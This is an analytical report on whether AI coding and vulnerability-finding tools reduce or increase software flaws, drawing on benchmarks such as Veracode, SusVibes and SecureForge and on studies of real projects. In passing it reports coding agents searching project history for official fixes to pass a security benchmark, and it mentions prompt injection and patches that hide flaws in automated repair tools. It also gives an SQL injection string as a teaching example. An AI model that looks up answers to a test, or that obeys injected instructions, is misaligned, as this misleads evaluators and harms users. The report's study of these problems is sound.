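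Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden flaws. In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 more, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox still had flaws to find after the April search, though some of the 81 may be in code that Mozilla added later, and a newer model may simply find more.

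The inference also assumes that people fix what the tools find. Mozilla did, with more than 100 people contributing code, but elsewhere most findings can go unfixed. Five months into Glasswing, VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixes for the 26,153 findings that Anthropic had claimed.

Finally, programmers keep adding flaws. Suppose they add 10 a month to a project, and installed fixes remove 5% of the existing flaws each month. The total will settle at 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. If coding agents raise the additions to 30 a month and nothing else changes, the total will climb towards 600. If AI tools also raise the share removed to 20%, it will fall to 150. In general, the total settles at the number added per month divided by the share removed per month. It never reaches zero while anyone is adding flaws, and it falls in the long run only if AI raises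 the share removed by a larger factor than it raises the number added.

That share probably differs a great deal between kinds of flaw. *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (Saxe, 2026) separates easy flaws, which a tool can recognise without knowing what the software is for, from hard ones, which depend on who should be allowed to do what. Saxe adds that modern programs are often part of larger systems spread across organisations that don't share their code, so no one tool can check the whole system. Carlini and colleagues mainly describe memory errors, which they chose partly because an existing tool can confirm them automatically. Success with memory errors is only limited evidence that AI tools will do as well with missing permission checks.

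## The view that the answer depends on the software and the period

AI tools may be clearing old flaws out of Firefox while people publish thousands of small AI-built applications that nobody will scan. Some people in security therefore think the answer depends on the software. They expect widely used, well-funded projects to lose flaws, and expect small applications, abandoned libraries and devices that never receive updates to gain flaws or keep the ones they have. Most of them also expect the answer to change over time, with a few bad years before security improves.

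### Schneier on old and instant software

Bruce Schneier gives the fullest version of this view in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an essay first published by CSO in April 2026. Instant software is his term for programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation and the user may delete afterwards. He thinks defenders will have the advantage in new software, whether commercial or instant, because AI tools that find and patch flaws could become a normal part of writing it. He is less confident about legacy software, particularly in internet-connected devices, because much of it has no security team and some of it can't be patched.

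Schneier mainly distinguishes new software from old software that is hard to update, not large projects from small ones. He accepts that instant software is "generally filled with vulnerabilities" today, but thinks it has some protection because outsiders usually can't get a copy of the code to study, short-lived programs expose their flaws only briefly, and custom programs vary more than copies of one product.

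These protections are incomplete. Schneier expects much instant software to stay on networks for a long time, and some of it to end up in shared libraries where attackers can download it. AI-written applications may also vary less than they appear to, since Kordonsky and colleagues could often predict scanner warnings in an application from its visible features. MyTube had almost none of these protections, because its code was public and people installed it for long-term use.

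### The five unknowns

Schneier names five unknowns that will decide who gains. One is how well AI tools can find flaws in commercial software without the source code. He expects them to do this well enough soon. Attackers could then search commercial products almost as easily as open-source ones, and vendors would need to search their own code first. If he is wrong, attackers will concentrate on open-source code, including the open-source libraries inside commercial products.

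Another is how much better AI will get at writing secure code, which affects how quickly new flaws appear. Models learn from a lot of insecure code, but tools that find flaws can help train them to write more secure code. This matters most for small applications, whose owners may never run a scanner or read a security advisory but would benefit from a better coding model without doing anything.

Schneier also doubts that AI will repair flaws as easily as it finds them, because a repair requires more testing and a better understanding of the whole program. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested models on both tasks in five nonpublic software environments, where the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The models scored higher on repair than on attack in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 follow-up tests, another exploit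 succeeded after a repair had stopped the first one. These results show that blocking one attack may leave the underlying flaw in place, but the tests weren't independent, so 18% isn't a reliable failure rate for AI repairs in general. Attackers benefit even from a perfect patch if customers are slow to install it.

It is also unknown how many flaws exist, how hard they are to find, whether AI can find the subtle ones, and how well attackers coordinate. Defenders could exhaust a small pool of flaws, but in a very large one they and the attackers would keep finding different flaws. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that the pool is large, based on how much the number of flaws found falls between successive searches. If one search removes 800 flaws and an equally thorough second search finds 720, a tenth fewer, then the first search probably removed about a tenth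 of the flaws, which puts the original pool at about 8,000. In HackerOne's example, weaker searches had suggested a pool of about 320. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws, so it benefits if customers think many remain.

In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview and earlier tools together found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code they searched. If the 271 flaws fixed in Firefox 150 were that share of the total, between 68 and 116 remained. OpenAI's model later found 81. Either it found most of the remaining flaws or the guess is too high for Firefox, although some of the 81 may be in newer code.

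In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, suggests two signs that fewer undiscovered bugs remain. Newly reported vulnerabilities should be in increasingly recent code, and the number of bug fixes should fall. Curl's fixes had not slowed when he wrote in April. In June, he reported in his weekly email that 18 vulnerabilities were awaiting announcement, up from 13 a week earlier. Curl could still be running out of undiscovered bugs quickly, since findings would rise before they fell, but nobody could tell from the numbers so far.

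Finally, Schneier doesn't know whether defenders will be able to trust their own AI tools. He is unsure whether anyone will ever solve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool reads. Attackers can also submit a patch that secretly adds a flaw. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research in which automated defences detected only about 62% of such attacks and attacking cost roughly a thousandth as much as defending. Manipulated tools would do the most damage in projects that accept automatic repairs with little human review, which may well be the projects that otherwise gain most from AI.

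### Four kinds of software

The table below applies this view to four kinds of software. Its entries are reasoning, not data.

| Kind of software | Expected inflow | Expected outflow |
|---|---|---|
| Major open-source project | Level or slightly up, if maintainers check changes before release | Strongly up, as AI tools search old code and many users update automatically |
| Company's internal code | Up with the volume of code | Up where the company has staff to repair and test, otherwise little changed |
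| Small AI-built web application | Strongly up, as more people publish such programs | Low, and mostly through the owner shutting the program down |
| Unpatchable device | None in devices already sold, though new models add some | Almost none until the owner replaces the device |

Better AI tools barely change the number of flaws in devices already in use, because nobody can repair them. But attackers can discover more of those flaws, which makes the devices more dangerous. *Patching is failing as a security paradigm*, an excerpt in Vice from a book by Schneier, describes the Amnesia botnet of 2017, a network of hijacked video recorders. The flaw it used had been public for a year and a fix existed, but owners couldn't apply it to existing machines.

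Fixing one kind of software can also endanger another. Device makers build open-source libraries into their products, so a library's published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it in devices that will never get the fix. Purdue University's security research centre, CERIAS, made this point about Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a common encryption library that also affected devices that were hard to patch.

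In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), Schneier and Barath Raghavan also divide systems by how easily someone can verify a flaw. A large cloud platform may be easy to patch, but its thousands of interacting services make it difficult to tell a real flaw from a false alarm. They recommend putting systems that people can't patch or verify behind tightly controlled layers, such as a firewall that its maker updates constantly. Such a layer can keep attackers from exploiting a flaw that hasn't been repaired.

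*Who will win the software vulnerability race?*, a blog post by the consultancy Advisera, predicts a "two-tier scenario" in which breaches fall at large companies while attacks concentrate on small firms and old industrial systems. There is some evidence that the benefits spread further. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing with Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from its models. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors.

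So part of the human effort moved to code that had less AI help. Mosk warns that some of the 57% fall may continue an earlier trend. The researchers also earn part of their income from bug bounties, so they presumably moved to vendors that pay and have someone to write the patch, whereas abandoned libraries usually have neither bounties nor maintainers.

### A bad period and a better one

Chauvin explains why the same technology could help attackers first and defenders later. Attackers can use only the flaws they have found that defenders have not. When both sides search only a small part of the code, they seldom find the same flaws, but the overlap grows as both search more of it.

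In a hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find the same share *s* of them, and defenders repair everything they find. Attackers are left with 1,000 × *s* × (1 − *s*) usable flaws. That is about 48 flaws when each side finds 5%, 250 when each finds half, 90 when each finds 90%, and 10 when each finds 99%. Equal improvements help attackers until both sides find half the flaws, and help defenders after that. In a device that nobody can patch, attackers keep all 1,000 × *s* flaws, so equal improvements always help them.

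Two assumptions here are unrealistic. Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same model to find many of the same flaws, which would leave attackers fewer to exploit. But defenders don't repair every flaw immediately, and users install the fixes even later, which leaves attackers more. He expects a difficult transition in 2026 and 2027, mainly because users install fixes slowly. This delay will matter much less once developers search new code for flaws before releasing it.

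The evidence that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed is mixed, at least for large vendors. Mosk found no sign that Glasswing firms took longer to fix flaws reported by a long-established outside programme, and his estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But his data only cover flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month, so there may be a large backlog missing from his data.

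Forecasts vary on how long the bad period will last. Schneier and Raghavan say there may be "a few years of constant hacks". The security writer Daniel Miessler, quoted in Schneier's *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance*, expects attackers to have the advantage for three to five years, and for much longer against weaker security teams. On his account, attackers might still have the advantage against a town council after they have lost it against a bank.

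In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) describe a possible later phase in which organisations use AI agents to patch products they have bought, without waiting for the vendor. Some abandoned software, which now gets almost no repairs, could then be fixed, but this also raises the question of who is liable when a customer's patch breaks the product. Adkins and colleagues call the whole sequence of phases speculation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats the balance between attack and defence as unsettled, and says it depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards.

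### Counting flaws or counting harm

If attackers never use most flaws, the total number may matter less than the number they do use. Chauvin compares the roughly 240 flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 with the about 4,000 rated critical that year, a ratio of 1 to 17. The comparison is rough because flaws on CISA's list can be older or less than critical. But it suggests that AI tools could remove many serious flaws without preventing any attacks.

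Mosk's results are consistent with this. The participating firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after Glasswing began, even though total disclosures rose by at least two thirds. Attackers were apparently not using the extra flaws. With such small numbers, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. It is also too early to see much prevention, because most of the zero-days used in the months after Glasswing began had probably been developed earlier.

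However, attackers could exploit far more flaws even if no new ones appeared. Chauvin thinks attackers ignore most critical flaws because they lack the time to exploit them, and AI that writes exploits could remove that limit. Small organisations would then lose their main protection, which is that attacking them isn't worth the time. Mosk's data give some reason to doubt that writing exploits is the main limit, since public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws grew by about two thirds while the number of those flaws exploited did not change. Breaking into a live network and making money from it also take time, though Chauvin expects AI to make those steps easier too.

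Counting exploited flaws also has a problem, because one severe flaw in common software can do more damage than thousands of minor ones. In 2017 attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax through one flaw in its web server software, two months after a patch became available. In April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy.Fail, a Linux flaw that lets anyone who can already run a program on a machine take full control of it. According to Schneier on Security, the exploit worked unmodified on most major versions of Linux.

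A better measure would add up the expected harm from each flaw, which is the chance that attackers use it multiplied by the number of people affected and the damage to each. In another invented example, 5,000 small applications each have 50 users and one flaw with a 2% yearly chance of attack, so attacks would affect an average of 5,000 people a year. A component with 10 million users has one flaw, with a 5% yearly chance of an attack that reaches all of them, so attacks on it would affect an average of 500,000. If the damage per person is the same, AI that removed the component's flaw and added the other 5,000 would have made people safer while greatly increasing the number of flaws.

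Maintainers already set priorities this way. Stenberg wrote that curl had brought its October 2026 release forward by a few weeks because of one significant flaw, with fixes for 21 less serious ones in the same version.

The measure is much harder to apply to all software, because the result depends heavily on small probabilities that nobody knows well. If the chance of an attack on the common component were 0.05% instead of 5%, the expected number of people affected would be 5,000, the same as for all the small applications together. A few months of attack data can't distinguish those two probabilities for a single flaw.

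## Laboratory tests of how secure AI-written code is

The number of flaws AI coding adds depends partly on how often the tools write insecure code. Most published figures on this come from laboratory tests, in which researchers give a model programming tasks that are easy to solve insecurely and count how often its solutions are insecure.

### A task with a trap

A typical task asks for a function that looks up a customer's orders by name. Here are two possible answers in Python, first an insecure one and then a secure one:

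```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = %s", (name,))
```

Both answers return the right orders for a customer called Smith, but the first inserts the visitor's input directly into the database command. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row and receives everybody's orders, an attack called SQL injection. The second answer passes the name separately, so the database never reads it as part of the command. The task usually doesn't mention security, and an ordinary test of whether the code works would probably accept both answers.

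Researchers judge the answers in two ways. Some run static analysis, which in this case looks for visitors' text reaching a database command unprotected. This takes little enough effort to use on many thousands of answers, but it can miss flaws and raise false alarms, as Kordonsky and colleagues found when they checked scanner warnings by hand. Others run the program and attack it, for example by typing the text above and checking whether other customers' orders come back. A successful attack is much better evidence of a flaw than a scanner warning. However, somebody has to write the attack for each task, and a failed attack shows only that the program withstood that particular attack.

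### Early experiments with Copilot and its users

Pearce and colleagues ran the first well-known test of this kind in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021). They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each of which invited a particular mistake, and had GitHub Copilot complete them. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, as judged mostly by a static-analysis tool. According to *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which compares such tests, the tasks covered 18 weakness categories and needed about 20 lines of code each, and the researchers didn't check whether the code worked. The study had no human control group, so it doesn't show whether programmers would have done better or worse.

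Two later experiments also included people working without AI, and their results differed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants short security-related tasks, such as encrypting a text, signing a message and querying a database. The 33 who could use an assistant built on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than the 14 who couldn't. In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to program a shopping list in C, a language in which memory errors are easy to make. Students with an AI assistant made critical security mistakes at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without one.

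The difference in tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. To encrypt a text, a programmer must choose between safe and unsafe library options, and someone who doesn't know cryptography can't tell whether the assistant chose well. Students writing C make plenty of memory errors without an assistant, so an assistant has less room to make things worse. The experiments also used different measures. Perry and colleagues graded whole answers, while Sandoval and colleagues counted mistakes relative to the amount of code. The samples were also so small that the results may not conflict.

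In the Perry experiment, participants who trusted the AI less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer flaws. Current models are far better programmers than the Codex models of 2022, so none of these percentages describes today's tools. But almost all of the larger tests since then have had no human participants, so they don't show whether AI makes code less secure than it would otherwise have been.

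### Veracode's series

Veracode has run much the same test since July 2025, so its reports are the longest regular record of how models have changed. Each model has to complete 80 pieces of code in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python. Each piece can be completed securely or insecurely, and the set covers four categories of weakness. The models don't have the tools a coding agent would have, and the prompts don't mention security. Veracode scores the answers with the static-analysis product it sells.

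Veracode's 45% failure rate comes from its first round of tests, which covered more than 100 models, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code* (2025). The corresponding pass rate of 55% barely changed for a year. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) again reported about 55%, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reported 56% in July, although almost all the code was syntactically correct. In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% across 18 models, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate at 73%.

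The best score rose by one percentage point in a year, from the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to 73%. Veracode described 73% as a record that broke a "previous high of 68%", and TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) repeated this, but the company's July 2026 infographic, *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?*, mentions the 72% score. The larger change was that other companies caught up with OpenAI. Anthropic's two models in the October 2025 round scored 49% and 50%, while its best model a year later scored 73%.

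The average also seems to depend on which models a round includes, so part of the rise from 56% in July to 62% in October may come from a different selection. The 18 models on the October leaderboard average 62%, but Veracode reports averages of 54% for general-purpose models and 51% for coding models. No average of those two groups can reach 62%, so the groups presumably include many older models. July's figures have the same mismatch, with group averages of 52% and 51% and a headline average of 56%.

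The four categories produce very different results:

| Weakness category | Pass rate, July 2026 | Pass rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography (CWE-327) | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | 12% | 13% |

In cross-site scripting, a web page treats an attacker's text as code and runs it in other visitors' browsers. In log injection, an attacker's text adds false entries to a program's record of events, which is usually much less serious. A model that always avoided the first two mistakes in the table and always made the other two would score 50% if the categories counted equally. Much of the long plateau near 55% therefore results from Veracode's choice of categories. On October's category figures, leaving out log injection would have raised the same models' average from about 51% to 63%.

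Veracode attributes most of the overall gain to cross-site scripting. But that category's three-point rise adds less than one point to the average of the four equally weighted categories, and the changes in all four together add 1.25 points. This is another sign that the overall and category figures cover different models.

Veracode has also changed its explanation of why models fail. In 2025 it said models scored low on cross-site scripting and log injection because they couldn't reliably follow untrusted data through a program. In 2026 it called cross-site scripting the easiest flaw to fix through pattern recognition, and kept the earlier explanation only for log injection. It offered no experiment to test either explanation.

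The evidence that reasoning helps is better. GPT-5, which works through a problem before answering, passed 70% of the 2025 tests, while OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT-5-chat passed 52%. The gap across all models was smaller in July 2026, when reasoning models passed 56% and non-reasoning models passed 51%. Programming language matters more than either factor. In October, models passed only 31% of the Java tests, compared with 57% to 64% of the tests in the other three languages.

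### Tests closer to real work

People increasingly use agents to build whole applications, which is much harder to score than completing one piece of code. *BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the server side of a web application, the part that stores data and handles requests. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 software frameworks to make 392 tasks, then tests whether the programs work and attacks them. None of the 11 models in the original study came close to reliably writing correct and secure code. The researchers could break into around half of the programs that worked.

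SusVibes, the benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, has agents add features to existing projects, which average 236,000 lines of code. Its makers started from more than 20,000 public commits that fixed a security flaw. For each suitable commit, they went back to the version before the fix, deleted the flawed feature and asked an agent to write it. They kept a task only if the original flawed version passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, and the repaired version passed both. The published version has 186 tasks from 79 weakness categories.

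One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The agent had to write the function that checks a password at login. For accounts with no usable password, the secure version performs a fake check so that the reply takes the normal time. The agent's version returned immediately. An attacker who measures response times could therefore learn that such accounts exist and use their names for phishing or for trying stolen passwords. The flaw doesn't itself let anyone log in, but the benchmark counts it the same as a mistake that gives an attacker control of the whole site.

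SWE-Agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working solutions in the original study, but almost four in five of them were insecure. Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has since run newer agents on an extended version of the benchmark. It found that agents were searching the projects' history for the official fixes, and added a check for this. The rows below come from its tables. The last column is the number of secure solutions divided by the number of working ones.

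| Agent and model | Works | Works and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 20.1% | 33% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1% | 22.9% | 25% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 87.2% | 23.5% | 27% |

Endor Labs ranks agents by the third column, which puts Cursor with GPT-5.5 first. But people mostly ship code that works, so the last column is a better guide to what they would ship. By that measure, GPT-5.5 does better in Codex than in Cursor, although Codex may have solved easier tasks. By either measure, the agents have improved a lot since Claude 4 Sonnet, but most of their working solutions are still insecure.

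Claude Fable 5.1 later took first place for both working and secure code, according to Endor Labs. By then, Endor Labs had stopped scoring some tasks that it considered unfair measures of secure coding, and was using them instead to catch agents that remembered the official fix. Those fixes are public, so later models may have seen them in training, and a model that remembered them would get a security score that is too high. A secure solution can also fail a test that accepts only one way of writing it. All of the SusVibes security tests were checked by hand for this problem.

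The benchmark can't show that agents are less careful than people, because it includes only features that human programmers had written insecurely. The human score on these tasks is therefore zero. An agent that makes a quarter of its working solutions secure has avoided mistakes that the original programmers made. This comparison is unfair to people, though, because it leaves out every feature they wrote securely the first time.

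Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* reports that the security company Theori had agents using five Anthropic and OpenAI models build 28 whole applications. Some followed a detailed specification, some came from a casual request, and others were rewrites of an old program. Theori's scanning platform produced 8,827 detections. After removing duplicates and building working attacks to check the rest, the company confirmed 434 flaws, or about 15 per application.

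Only about 5% of the detections were confirmed. Many of the rest were duplicates, and some may be real flaws that are hard to demonstrate, so they weren't all false alarms. Still, a raw count of scanner detections can be very misleading. Theori sells automated security testing, so it has an interest in finding many flaws, but it confirmed each one with an attack, which is a much stricter standard than most vendors apply.

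Theori expected to find many injection flaws but found hardly any. The models protected their database commands and cleaned up visitors' input without prompting. This roughly agrees with Veracode's results for SQL injection but seems to contradict them for cross-site scripting, where the models Veracode tested failed more than 80% of the tasks. One likely reason is that modern web frameworks often make text harmless when they display it, so a whole application can be safe even if a scanner flags one function in isolation. Theori also tested only models from the two companies that lead Veracode's ranking.

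The most common flaws in Theori's applications, at 21% of the total, let an attacker overload the server or run up a large bill. Passwords and secret keys left in the code made up nearly half of the critical flaws. Mistakes in access control, which let users reach other people's data, rose from 11% of the flaws in small applications to 28% in a rewritten content management system. Theori attributes this to agents checking ownership easily in one place but tending to leave gaps when the same rule has to hold across hundreds of addresses. If so, tests of short functions will miss some of the most important mistakes, including those that AI adds when it rewrites old programs.

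### Telling the model to write secure code

Tests that never mention security may understate how well models do when a developer asks for secure code. The SusVibes researchers tried two kinds of instruction with SWE-Agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, which already had a general reminder about security. Naming the exact weakness category to avoid raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked fell slightly, from 57% to 55.4%. When the agent was asked to identify the likely categories itself, 14.5% of solutions worked and were secure, and 50% worked. There was usually only one category to find per task, and the agent often missed it despite listing about seven.

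More detailed instructions seem to help more. In *SecureForge*, Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for such instructions automatically. They had a language model turn examples from the CWE catalogue into ordinary Python tasks, and kept the tasks for which a model's answer triggered a warning from the scanner Semgrep. They then reworded these tasks repeatedly to produce 80,000 varied ones. A new wording always replaced the old one if it led to insecure code at least as often. Otherwise, it replaced the old one with a probability equal to its failure rate divided by the old one's. For example, a wording that led to insecure code 20% of the time would replace one that did so 40% of the time in half of cases. This let the wording vary widely while favouring tasks for which models often wrote insecure code.

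Finally, an optimiser wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every task. It ran the model, used the lines that Semgrep had flagged to revise the instructions, and kept the versions that worked best. Einstein and colleagues estimate that such a search costs about $150 per model.

They compared the results on 250 new tasks. Models that were told which weaknesses to avoid, and to write secure production code, still produced flagged code 23% of the time. The optimised instructions reduced the rate of flagged code by up to 48%, depending on the model, and the code passed about as many functional tests. Results also improved somewhat on 203 tasks that the optimiser had never seen, adapted from real coding sessions. This suggests that the instructions taught the models something more general than how to pass one artificial set of tasks.

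The researchers chose tasks that tend to produce insecure code, so the 23% does not estimate how often models write it in ordinary use. They call their results a lower bound because Python prevents most memory errors and real sessions take many steps, but their choice of tasks raises the figure. A more serious problem is that Semgrep both guided the optimiser and scored the results. The instructions could have led the models to avoid the patterns Semgrep recognises without making the code correspondingly safer from attack. Repeating the evaluation with working attacks would show whether this happened.

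### From a failure rate to a flaw density

Veracode cautioned in July that its tests reflect only selected tasks and leave out scanning, safety rules and human review, according to the Russian article *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026). Its 38% failure rate in October therefore doesn't mean that 38% of AI-written code is vulnerable. But Veracode's own infographic for its July report makes this mistake, stating that the 44% failure rate at the time "applies to half a codebase".

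Getting from a failure rate to a flaw density takes at least three more numbers:

flaw density = *t* × *f* × *m* × *e*,

where *t* is the number of traps per thousand lines, *f* is the share of traps the model falls into, *m* is the share of those mistakes that reviewers and scanners miss, and *e* is the share of the remaining ones that an attacker can reach and use. Veracode measures *f* for four kinds of trap. Suppose *f* is 38%, reviewers miss half the mistakes and attackers can use half of what is left. If there is one trap per thousand lines, the density is about 0.1 flaws per thousand lines, or 10 in a program of 100,000 lines. If traps are ten times rarer, the same program has one flaw. A payment system probably contains many more traps than a page that shows the weather, and none of these tests counts them.

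Agents may also change the other numbers. A tool that reviews code before release would lower *m*, and an agent that writes three times as many lines to do the same job might lower *t* without making the program safer. There is also no matching figure for people, so researchers have compared human and AI commits in real projects.

The tests are more useful for comparing models on the same tasks, since the other three numbers then matter less. Suppose real flaw density fell in proportion to Veracode's average failure rate, which went from 45% to 38% between July 2025 and October 2026. A company could then write about 18% more code without adding more flaws than before. If it switched from an average 2025 model to one of the two best in October 2026, which fail 27% of the tasks, it could write about 67% more. A company that doubled its output would still add more flaws than before in either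 case.

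## Flaws in AI-written code in real projects

Studies of real projects include the editing, reviewing and harmless tasks that laboratory tests leave out, but researchers have to work out afterwards which code AI wrote and which change introduced a flaw. Some studies find several times as many security warnings in AI-written code as in human code, while others find no difference or a small advantage for AI.

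### Deciding whether AI wrote the code

Most studies identify AI-written code by the signatures that coding agents leave in commits. Some agents commit under their own account, some add a line to the commit message naming the agent as co-author, and some add a tag to the developer's name. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for these signatures and for the configuration files that agents read. They checked 495 detections by hand. All the account matches were correct, as were about 90% of the message signatures and 87% of the name tags in the April 2026 data.

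Missed code is a bigger problem than false matches. In the October 2025 data, a search for Claude Code's own account found 28,154 commits, while a search that included message signatures found 850,157. The account search found only 3.3% of the larger total, which is itself a minimum. Signatures are much less useful for finding code by OpenAI's Codex. AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, contains 814,522 from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with its signature. Projects often squash a pull request into a single commit when they accept it, which erases the signature.

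Researchers count unsigned AI code as human-written, which makes AI and human code look more alike than they are. Suppose AI code has four flaws per 10,000 lines and human code has one. If AI wrote half of the code counted as human, that group would have 2.5 flaws per 10,000 lines, and the flaw rate of AI code would appear to be 1.6 times as high instead of four times.

Session logs avoid most of this problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had installed a tool that records everything their agent does. The tool compares the agent's edits with the code the developer commits and labels each line as the agent's or the person's. It can mislabel lines when both edit the same file at once. The larger weakness is the sample, which contains only 589 people, all early users of a new tool who agreed to publish their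 logs. About 16% of the sessions come from the toolmaker's own project.

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub for comments crediting an AI, such as "by ChatGPT", and ran the static-analysis tool CodeQL on 7,703 of the files they found. They reported 4,241 findings, though 87.9% of the AI-generated code had none that matched a CWE category. Python code had findings about twice as often as JavaScript. They collected the files in February 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and more than 90% came from ChatGPT. They had no human-written files for comparison, so their figures can't show whether AI made the code worse.

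A classifier estimates from a file's style whether AI wrote it, so it doesn't need a signature. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combined five detectors and tested the combination on equal numbers of AI-written files and human-written files from 2008–2010. It was right 71.8% of the time. Its reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly labelled about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written. At those rates, in a project where AI wrote 100 of 1,000 files, it would correctly label about 72 files as AI-written and wrongly label about 258 human-written ones, so fewer than a quarter of the files it labelled as AI-written would be.

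Wang and colleagues then applied the classifier to the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. It labelled between 25% and 45% of files as AI-written, depending on the programming language. Many of these labels are probably wrong. False alarms alone could produce a figure of 29%, and the classifier also put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, even though the main AI coding tool that year was Copilot's line completion and ChatGPT did not appear until November.

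### Tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it

The standard way to trace a bug is the SZZ method, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has five steps:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, either by searching commit messages for words like "fix" or by following the link in a security advisory.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Go back to the version just before the fix and look up which commit last changed each of those lines. The version-control program Git has a command for this, called `blame`.
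4. Discard commits that can't be responsible, such as those made after somebody had already reported the bug and those that changed only the spacing.
5. Treat the remaining commits as the ones that introduced the bug.

The MyTube flaw shows how SZZ can identify the wrong commit. The patch removed the passkey registration address from a list of addresses that anyone could call, so SZZ would look up the commit that last changed that line, which is probably the one that added the address. But if an agent had reorganised the list since then, SZZ would attribute the earlier mistake to the agent.

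The patch also added an administrator check. New lines have no history, so if the developer had fixed the flaw with that check alone, SZZ would have found nothing. This is a serious gap for security research because many flaws are missing checks. SZZ can also miss flaws that arise when a change in one file lets attackers reach old code in another.

SZZ finds only bugs that somebody has noticed and fixed. Most AI-written code is recent, so people have had less time to find and fix its bugs. A fair comparison therefore has to track AI and human changes for the same length of time.

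### Studies that find AI-written code worse

Baumann and colleagues didn't need SZZ. They ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the warnings that appeared only afterwards, in files the commit had changed. They call a session vibe coding if the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, and human-only if it wrote none, for example because the developer used it only to explain code. An earlier version of the paper gave quite different rates from the September 2026 version:

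| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines, earlier version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (vibe coding) | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Agent and person together | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Person only | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All commits | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The vibe-coding rate fell from about nine times the human-only rate to just under four times. The paper's appendix on the differences between releases doesn't discuss this change, but it reports that between April and September the number of sessions more than tripled, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Better models may explain part of the drop in the vibe-coding rate, but the human-only rate rose by half over the same period, and programmers presumably didn't get that much worse in a few months. The rates therefore seem to depend heavily on which projects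 are in the sample.

The overall rate of 0.13 is also surprisingly low. Vibe coding makes up 41% of sessions, joint work 34% and human-only work 25%, so an average weighted by sessions would be about 0.27. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the overall rate pools all lines, so a commit of 50,000 lines counts a thousand times as much as one of 50. A pooled rate of 0.13 would mean that vibe-coded lines make up at most about 6% of the total, even allowing for rounding.

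If that is right, some of the other commits must be enormous. Developers sometimes commit copied libraries or files generated by a program, which can add tens of thousands of lines they didn't write. If the human-only group contains many such lines and they trigger few warnings, its rate is too low, and the rate for code people wrote may be closer to the vibe-coded rate. Comparing commits of similar size, with generated files removed, would show how much of the difference remains.

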